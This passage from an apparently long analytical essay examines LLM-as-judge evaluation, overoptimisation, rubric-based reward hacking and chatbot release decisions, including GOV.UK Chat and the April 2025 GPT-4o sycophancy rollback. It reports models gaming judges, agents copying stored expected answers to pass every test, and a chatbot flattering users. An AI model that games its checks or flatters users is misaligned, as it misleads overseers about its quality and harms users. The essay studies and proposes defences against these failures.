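Here d measures how far the optimised responses have moved from the original ones. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The constant α describes the early benefit of optimisation and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

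Larger proxies and more training labels led to better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy during optimisation should raise the final gold score, but they didn't test this.

The experiment couldn't detect errors that the gold model shared with the proxies, or cases in which human labels don't reflect what people want. Reward models also differ from a judge that follows a written rubric. The shape of the curve is therefore more useful to a development team than the numbers.

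### Changing weights, selecting outputs and rewriting prompts

Wahi's paper compares three ways of optimising a system: training its weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. It reports no new experiments with language models. The five-response example uses one list of scores for the judge and another for the independent measure, and best-of-n ends with a gap of 0.90 between the two scores. The paper lists possible defences, such as panels of judges and limits on prompt edits, without testing any.

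Its main mathematical result limits how much a judge's overrating can grow:

growth in overrating ≤ M × √(KL divergence / 2)

M is the width of the range of possible errors. For pass or fail verdicts, M is 2, and choosing the better-scoring of two responses could increase the overrating by up to 62 percentage points. That limit is too loose for a release decision. It is even less useful for prompts, because the length of an edit doesn't determine the KL divergence, and a one-line instruction can change a chatbot's behaviour more than a long one. Wahi concludes that none of the three methods is always safest. But developers can read prompts, and may notice an instruction that only raises the judge's score.

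The best evidence on training a model's weights against a judge comes from two experiments in 2026. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to satisfy a judge that checked medical and science answers against a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models from different companies applied the same criteria as an independent measure. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel models marked as unmet.

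| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Wrongly accepted, medicine | Wrongly accepted, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% in medicine, 76% in science | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% in both | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge's 83% agreement is close to the 85% on MT-Bench that made GPT-4 look reliable as a judge. By the end of training, however, the panel rejected about two thirds of the medical criteria that the weaker judge newly accepted.

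The stronger judge greatly reduced this problem and applied the rubric fairly well, but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate.

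*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in a small model trained on medical rubrics with Doubao-mini as the judge. When a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written and the training had not used.

The researchers attribute much of the damage to adding up the criteria, because an answer that misses the crucial decision can recover the points by meeting easier criteria. They therefore grouped related criteria, counted a group only if the answer met all of them, and added a condition that would fail the whole group. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference. A release test that adds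 up criteria can have the same weakness, since several minor successes can offset a missed emergency referral. A separate minimum for each essential criterion, as in Komarla and Szymanski's exit rule, prevents this.

Selecting among a few outputs has been less harmful, but also less useful than a judge's overall accuracy would suggest. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, partly because two thirds of the comparisons were ties. In a separate test on pairs, asking the judge directly which response was better raised this figure from 21% to 61%. A team comparing two versions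 could likewise show the judge both answers to each question, as long as it still grades them separately for the release test.

### Agents that rewrite their own prompts

The most detailed evidence on prompts comes from a field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026). It describes several months of running automated systems that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code. One language model diagnosed failures, a second rewrote the prompt and a third reviewed the change. The system kept a new prompt if the pass rate on its training cases didn't fall.

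In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanation of each defect in a contract with a human reviewer's explanation. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that the explanations used vocabulary the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects, an independent measure, did not change. The compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each, and no number of cases below 20 can produce both percentages, so the two rates may not cover the same cases.

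In a test of contract analysis, agents passed all 47 cases by finding stored copies of the expected answers, a second gap that didn't involve the judge's opinions. When Wahi removed their access to files, they passed 68.1% of the cases. One faulty case had revealed the problem, because its expected answer was so absurd that no agent would have given it without copying. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

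Wahi also tried to improve the judge that rated code. After four rounds of rewriting its rubric, agreement with the reference ratings had fallen from 25 of 54 software directories to 23. Asking the judge to explain its rating before giving a score then raised agreement to 28. Wahi regards this as the only change that worked, but a gain of three directories over the original could easily be luck. When the team tuned the judge on 15 directories, agreement reached 80% on those but was 52% on all 54. Some of that drop may come from the labels, since engineers had rated only 15 of the directories and a model had rated the rest.

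The main remedy was a set of fixed rules that could overrule the language model reviewing the changes. The rules limited the number of edits and examples, rejected instructions to read files or run commands, and checked that the output still had the right format. The system also undid any change that lowered the pass rate. In about 50 rounds, these controls stopped 13 changes. The reviewer had approved six of them, including one that reduced a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

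This is good evidence that a language model can't predict how well a prompt will perform by reading it. It is weaker evidence that the rules prevent overoptimisation, because Wahi did not run the same systems without them. In some of the tests, the pass rate also came from a judge, so the system would keep a change that got more outputs past the judge without making them better.

### Experiments with people as the independent measure

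Few experiments have used qualified people to check what optimisation did. Two that did reached different conclusions.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), a language model revised 23 college application essays five times. A second copy of the same model graded each draft and suggested improvements. The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities degrees or jobs teaching humanities, and assigned three of them to grade each essay by the same rubric. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores were similar to the human graders' for the original essays but much higher after revision. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

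In this experiment, the gap between the judge's scores and people's scores was no longer statistically significant when the judge and the writer had seen different numbers of earlier drafts. A separate copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time also gave scores close to people's. A team should therefore have its judge grade each response without seeing earlier drafts or its own previous comments.

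*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result. A model was trained to write research plans, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. For each task, the judge had a rubric drawn from a published paper that the model writing the plan could not see. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the research goals.

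Optimising against a judge can therefore produce improvements that experts recognise, even when the judge is no more capable than the system it grades. Specific rubrics and a strict length limit probably helped. Goel and colleagues introduced the limit after early plans grew much longer. They used the experts only for the final evaluation, so the model couldn't adapt to the experts' preferences. But neither experiment tested whether a product met a release standard.

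### How much of this applies to manual changes

A team that changes its chatbot by hand optimises against the judge much less than a training run does. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge graded about 154,000 responses during one run, and each grade helped adjust the model's weights. A team that makes 40 changes and tests each on 1,000 responses collects 40,000 verdicts but uses them to make only 40 decisions. Developers also know what the product is for and can reject a change that seems to raise only the judge's grades. A collapse like the one in that experiment is therefore unlikely.

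Overstated progress is much more likely, because developers usually build each version on the last. Suppose they try 40 changes and keep those that raise the judge pass rate. Each change typically moves the expert pass rate up or down by half a percentage point, and the judge's estimate of that effect is typically off by about as much, perhaps because the new style raises its scores. The developers would keep about 20 changes, which would raise the judge pass rate by about 11 points and the expert pass rate by fewer than 6. Another 40 changes would double the gap between the two rates. This assumes that changes are as likely to hurt as to help, which is pessimistic for a competent team, but even a gap half as large could let a chatbot pass its release test too early.

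Experiments with only a few rounds support this concern. Pan and colleagues saw scores diverge within five revisions, and Wahi's optimiser ran for about five rounds per test. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), a model converted pictures of tables into web code, then revised its work seven times using a judge's comments. Kim measured accuracy independently of the judge, through an exact comparison with the correct table. On one set of 476 tables, accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 44% of the decline coming in the first revision. On another set of 272, accuracy barely changed.

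In Kim's control experiment, accuracy fell just as much when the model received a general instruction to improve instead of the judge's comments. Much of the harm came from rewriting work that was already good, and the judge did not detect it. A regression suite can catch this kind of damage.

### A second judge that developers never use

Teams can keep a second judge out of development and run it only on release candidates. If the pass rate rises much more under the development judge than under the second judge, the chatbot may be adapting to the development judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes this comparison every 20 training steps, using a stronger model from a different family as the second judge. It checks whether the gap between the two scores grows, because a judge that is consistently strict or lenient can't make the gap grow.

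A second judge can also confirm that an improvement is not specific to the first. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 to find better prompts, then had judges from other model families grade the same answers. Its method scored higher than a rival method under every judge. The choice of judge for development may matter too. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts tuned to a lenient judge transferred better to a strict judge than the reverse, because prompts tuned to a strict judge often fitted particular cases too closely. However, the study measured success with judge models rather than lawyers.

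The second judge should not rely only on the same rubric. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, three strong judges approved of a model's answers when they used the rubric but considered them worse when they judged without it. But judges without a rubric can disagree sharply. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge preferred the untrained model's science answers in 1% of comparisons and another preferred them in 90%.

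Adding judges doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to experts' views. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared rankings of AI systems by specialists and by leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rankings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the specialists', but those of a panel that combined several models had a correlation of −0.07. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which system was best, though. Agreement between two judges is therefore a poor reason to release a chatbot, but it makes sense to call in experts if the gap between the judges grows.

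### Fixed checks and expert review

Ordinary code can check some requirements exactly, such as whether a link works or a quoted price matches the database. A chatbot can't pass these checks by sounding convincing. Kim found that no method of choosing among the revisions by the judge's scores did better on both sets of tables than keeping the first output, although better revisions existed. Exact comparison with the correct tables could identify those revisions, but only because the correct tables were already known. Most chatbot answers have no such reference, so fixed checks can rule out certain faults but can't show that an answer is good. Developers can also satisfy the checks without improving anything else.

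Experts can review what code can't check. None of these experiments tested having experts review the highest-scoring responses, but the way selection works is a strong reason to do it. In the five-response example, 4% of the system's ordinary responses are overrated, and a random sample of 20 would include none of them 44% of the time. After best-of-64 selection, 93% of the selected responses are overrated, so an expert who read even a few would notice.

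If a judge only passes or fails responses, experts can read responses to questions that the previous version failed and the new one passes, instead of the highest-scoring responses. These show what the latest changes taught the chatbot to do, much like the newly accepted criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues tracked. By the end of training, a sample of 20 newly accepted medical criteria would have included about 13 errors with their weaker judge and three or four with the stronger one. A sample of that size is too small to measure either judge's error rate precisely, but large enough to tell the two rates apart.

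As in calibration, the experts should not see the judge's comments. This sample can't replace the random one used to estimate the expert pass rate.

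## Release records of deployed chatbots

Few of these experiments tested whether a real product was ready for release. Launch records are better evidence of how teams decide this, although the teams choose what to publish. Three cases have fairly detailed records: the British government's GOV.UK Chat, a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days, and a later update for conversations with users in distress.

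### GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built its first chatbot prototype in July 2023 and tested it with hundreds of invited users later that year. Nearly 70% found the answers useful, but the answers fell short of the accuracy "demanded for a site like GOV.UK", according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, so a wrong answer could do more harm than one from an ordinary chatbot.

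As the team improved the system, experts at HMRC, the tax authority, scored its answers. GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) adds that the team compared answers with examples by content designers. More than 10,000 people then asked about 26,000 questions in two public pilots. In March 2026, GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The team felt confident enough to offer the chatbot to everyone using the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users by May, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

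DSIT, the government's technology department, published a record in October 2025 that describes how the team divided the grading. During development, judge models measured qualities such as factual precision and recall (roughly, the share of stated facts that are right and the share of necessary facts that appear). People then graded accuracy, completeness and the quality of the interaction, and the team based its estimates for stakeholders on their grades. This division is sensible because a judge model saves little work at the release itself. But GDS later said its accuracy scores came from both experts and automated tools, so it is unclear how much the 90% score depends on judge models.

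The team's assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content, and many of the answers they rated inaccurate dealt with only part of the question. The other 10% are therefore not all false, but nobody outside the team knows how many are.

Public code contains a few details about the judges. GDS's *govuk-chat-evaluation*, a guide to the team's testing tool, mentions judge models from Amazon's Nova family. Another judge, gpt-oss-120b, checks whether an answer is faithful to the pages the chatbot retrieved. According to *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025), this judge lists the facts in the pages and the claims in the answer. It then marks each claim "yes" if the facts support it, "no" if they contradict it and "idk" if it can't tell. The score is the share of claims not marked "no".

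This metric is lenient by design. If seven of an answer's ten claims come from the pages and the chatbot invented the other three, the answer still scores 100% unless a page contradicts one of those three. The team's own groundedness criterion is stricter because it requires answers to follow the retrieved content.

The score can be misleading. In one of the developer's tests, a bug left the judge with no pages. The judge marked every claim it assessed "idk", and the answer received a perfect score with the explanation that it "fully aligns with the retrieval context". A colleague later found the bug, which affected a command that developers run by hand. There is no sign that it influenced the published figures. A team could catch this kind of leniency by planting a few unsupported claims in its calibration set.

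GDS does not appear to have published a release threshold, how closely the judge models agreed with its experts, or how closely the experts agreed with each other. DSIT notes that the evaluation datasets are not public either. In a March 2026 answer to Parliament about the chatbot's testing, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister cited user testing and "independent evaluation" but no threshold.

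In the app pilot, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. If the 90% accuracy figure comes from that review, its sampling error is less than two percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether the team used similar questions and equally strict graders for the 76% and the 90%. The chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so if the 90% covers only those it answered, about 79% of all questions within its scope receive an accurate answer.

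The team released the chatbot without publicity on 26 March 2026 and watched how people used it before the official launch on 14 May. In those weeks more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but does not specify the measure.

Outside experts were less impressed by its tax answers. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) tested common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports an accuracy below 90%, though on a much smaller sample and without an exact figure. In one case, the chatbot said giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax, but tax may be due because the rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value.

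Both results could be right, because a chatbot can score well on average and still do badly on one topic. If a fifth of the questions were about tax and the chatbot got 75% of those right, it would need only 94% on the rest to average 90%. Tax is among the topics users ask about most, so it should probably have its own minimum score. Outsiders could test other topics with CitizenQuery-UK, an open benchmark of questions about government services from the Open Data Institute (ODI).

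The rise from 76% to 90% is not evidence that using judge models to guide development works. Over the same period, the team replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's, improved retrieval and taught the chatbot to ask clarifying questions. GDS credits both its data scientists and better underlying models. A team with the same new models but no judge might have improved as much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

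On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how the company chose the update. Engineers built many candidates and kept the few with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some users in A/B tests, giving each group a different version. Users preferred the responses of a candidate called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

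Experienced staff also tried the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). Three employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a different account, in which the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. If so, the company overruled a specific objection and not just a vague feeling. In both accounts, the favourable user tests decided the matter.

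None of the release tests measured sycophancy. The case therefore shows a gap in what the tests covered, but it doesn't show that a judge model made an error. OpenAI doesn't say whether judge models graded its offline tests. Even a judge that agreed with experts on every existing criterion would have missed the sycophancy, and more expert labels for those criteria wouldn't have helped. The A/B tests may also have been accurate, since the users who tried the model apparently liked it.

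The company could have found the gap beforehand. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. A team can look for similar gaps by checking, for each rule in its written standards, which test would fail if the chatbot broke that rule.

The cause of the flattery is less certain. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. This resembles overoptimisation, with users' approval in place of a judge's score. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without each change.

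OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would block launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already mentioned more user testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* later listed reduced sycophancy among that model's advances.

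Restoring the old version did not fully solve the problem. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Those updates included the March version that the company had just restored. A rule that each new version must be no worse than the last would therefore have allowed a good deal of sycophancy.

### GPT-5 and sensitive conversations

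OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both automated scores and clinicians' findings for an update to GPT-5 that the company released on 3 October 2025. The update concerned users who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded whether responses broke the company's policies. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

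| Topic | Automated compliance, August to October GPT-5 | Fall in automated failures | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |

The two columns on the right have different baselines. The judge models compared the update with the August version of GPT-5, and the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The much larger improvement on mental health that the automated scores suggest is therefore not directly comparable with the improvement the clinicians found.

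The different baselines probably don't explain the whole gap. If the clinicians, like the judge models, had rejected 8% of the new version's responses on mental health, a fall of 39% would mean that they had rejected only about 13% of GPT-4o's. The judge models rejected 73% of the August GPT-5's responses, and GPT-5 is very unlikely to have been that much worse than GPT-4o. The two tests must have used different conversations, different standards, or both.

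OpenAI built its new automated tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

Disagreement among the clinicians also makes their figure hard to interpret. They agreed on 71% to 77% of responses, about as often as HealthBench's physicians did. Random errors by the clinicians would shrink the measured improvement, as a judge's errors do. For example, if each clinician is wrong at random on 15% of responses, two of them will agree about 75% of the time. A real 80% fall in bad responses, from 40% to 8%, would then be measured as a fall of about 52%, from 43% to 21%. The clinicians' smaller figure therefore doesn't prove that the judge models exaggerated the improvement.

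OpenAI also estimates that the update reduced non-compliant responses in real conversations about mental health by 65% compared with the August version. The automated test, which used the same baseline, showed an 89% reduction. Part of the difference is expected because the test concentrated on known weaknesses. The 65% estimate is also fragile because only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a small change in how the company detects them can change the result considerably.

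The company also estimates a 65% fall for suicide and self-harm, but around the same time it expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. Some of the improvement in real use may therefore be due to changes outside the model.

The company could have calibrated its judge models with little extra work by running them on the 1,800 responses that the clinicians had reviewed. If it did, it hasn't published the results. It also reports the clinicians' findings only as relative reductions, so readers can't tell whether the clinicians considered 5% or 50% of the new responses undesirable. A release bar would have to use that percentage.

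### Thresholds in other release records

Public release records that state both a minimum judge score and an expert check are still hard to find in 2026. Komarla and Szymanski proposed a rule that has both, but it comes from a system that its team did not release. GOV.UK Chat has an expert check but no published minimum score. In the October 2025 case, OpenAI published the judge models' scores but not the minimum scores required.

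The company stated no minimum score, so readers can't tell how it weighed small declines. Between August and October, the score for extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925. On a test of 4,000 factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. The company may have been reasonable to accept these declines in exchange for a large improvement in mental-health conversations. The GDS team aims to improve one criterion without harming the others, and by that standard the update would have needed more work.

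Later records suggest that OpenAI kept its new tests. *GPT-5.1* includes mental health and emotional reliance in the safety review before release, along with a harder set of cases based on real conversations. *GPT-Live* compares the new voice models' scores on adversarial prompts with those of the previous voice model. The main model's mental-health score rose from 0.57 to 0.84, and the company concludes that the new models are at least as safe on these prompts. The increase is useful evidence of progress, but a release standard would also set a minimum acceptable score.

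Published cases can't establish how often a miscalibrated judge leads to a bad release. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within two days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. Someone who receives a wrong answer about capital gains tax may not discover the error until much later, and is unlikely to learn whether a judge model had passed similar answers in testing. The lack of well-documented failures of this kind is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

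### When experts object to a passing score

In April 2025, a few testers' unease was a better guide to whether an update was ready than the scores were. The main argument for letting experts block a release that has passed its tests is that they can notice faults nobody thought to include in the rubric. Caution also makes sense because wrongly delaying a good update usually loses a company some days or weeks, whereas a bad update to ChatGPT reaches hundreds of millions of people.

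The main objection is that small, informal reviews are unreliable. Even the clinicians in the October review, who judged specific kinds of response, disagreed on about a quarter of cases. Testers asked for a general impression may well disagree more, and some who tried the April update were mainly concerned about its tone and style.

Hindsight also makes the testers look better, because people remember the ignored warning that turned out to be right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, but it hasn't published how often testers felt uneasy about the others. If they felt the same about every update, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

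The effect of a veto depends heavily on how many testers must object. Suppose five testers try each version independently, and each objects to a good version 10% of the time and to a bad one 50% of the time.

| Objections needed to block a release | Good versions blocked | Bad versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 97% |
| Two | 8% | 81% |
| Three | 1% | 50% |

If any single tester can block a release, the team will hold back four in ten good versions. Requiring two objections avoids most of these delays and still stops most bad versions. The calculation assumes that the testers don't influence each other, so the team should collect their opinions separately before they discuss the model.

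Whether an objection can be checked also matters. The tax experts objected to a particular answer, the one about the gifted house, and identified the rule it got wrong. One competent person can check such a complaint against the law in minutes, and if the fault is serious, it should block the release whatever the average score. A remark that a model feels off can't be checked this way. OpenAI has promised to block launches on qualitative signals, but it has not specified how strong those signals must be.

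When testers object only vaguely, the best compromise is probably to delay the release and turn the objection into a test. The team asks them for examples, writes a criterion and has other experts grade new responses without knowing which version produced them. In April 2025, the company could have collected 50 conversations in which users proposed bad ideas. If the new version flattered the user in 40% of them and the old version in 15%, a standard comparison would have detected the difference about four times in five. As well as comparing the versions, the experts would have had to grade each response on its own, because the March version was already too flattering.
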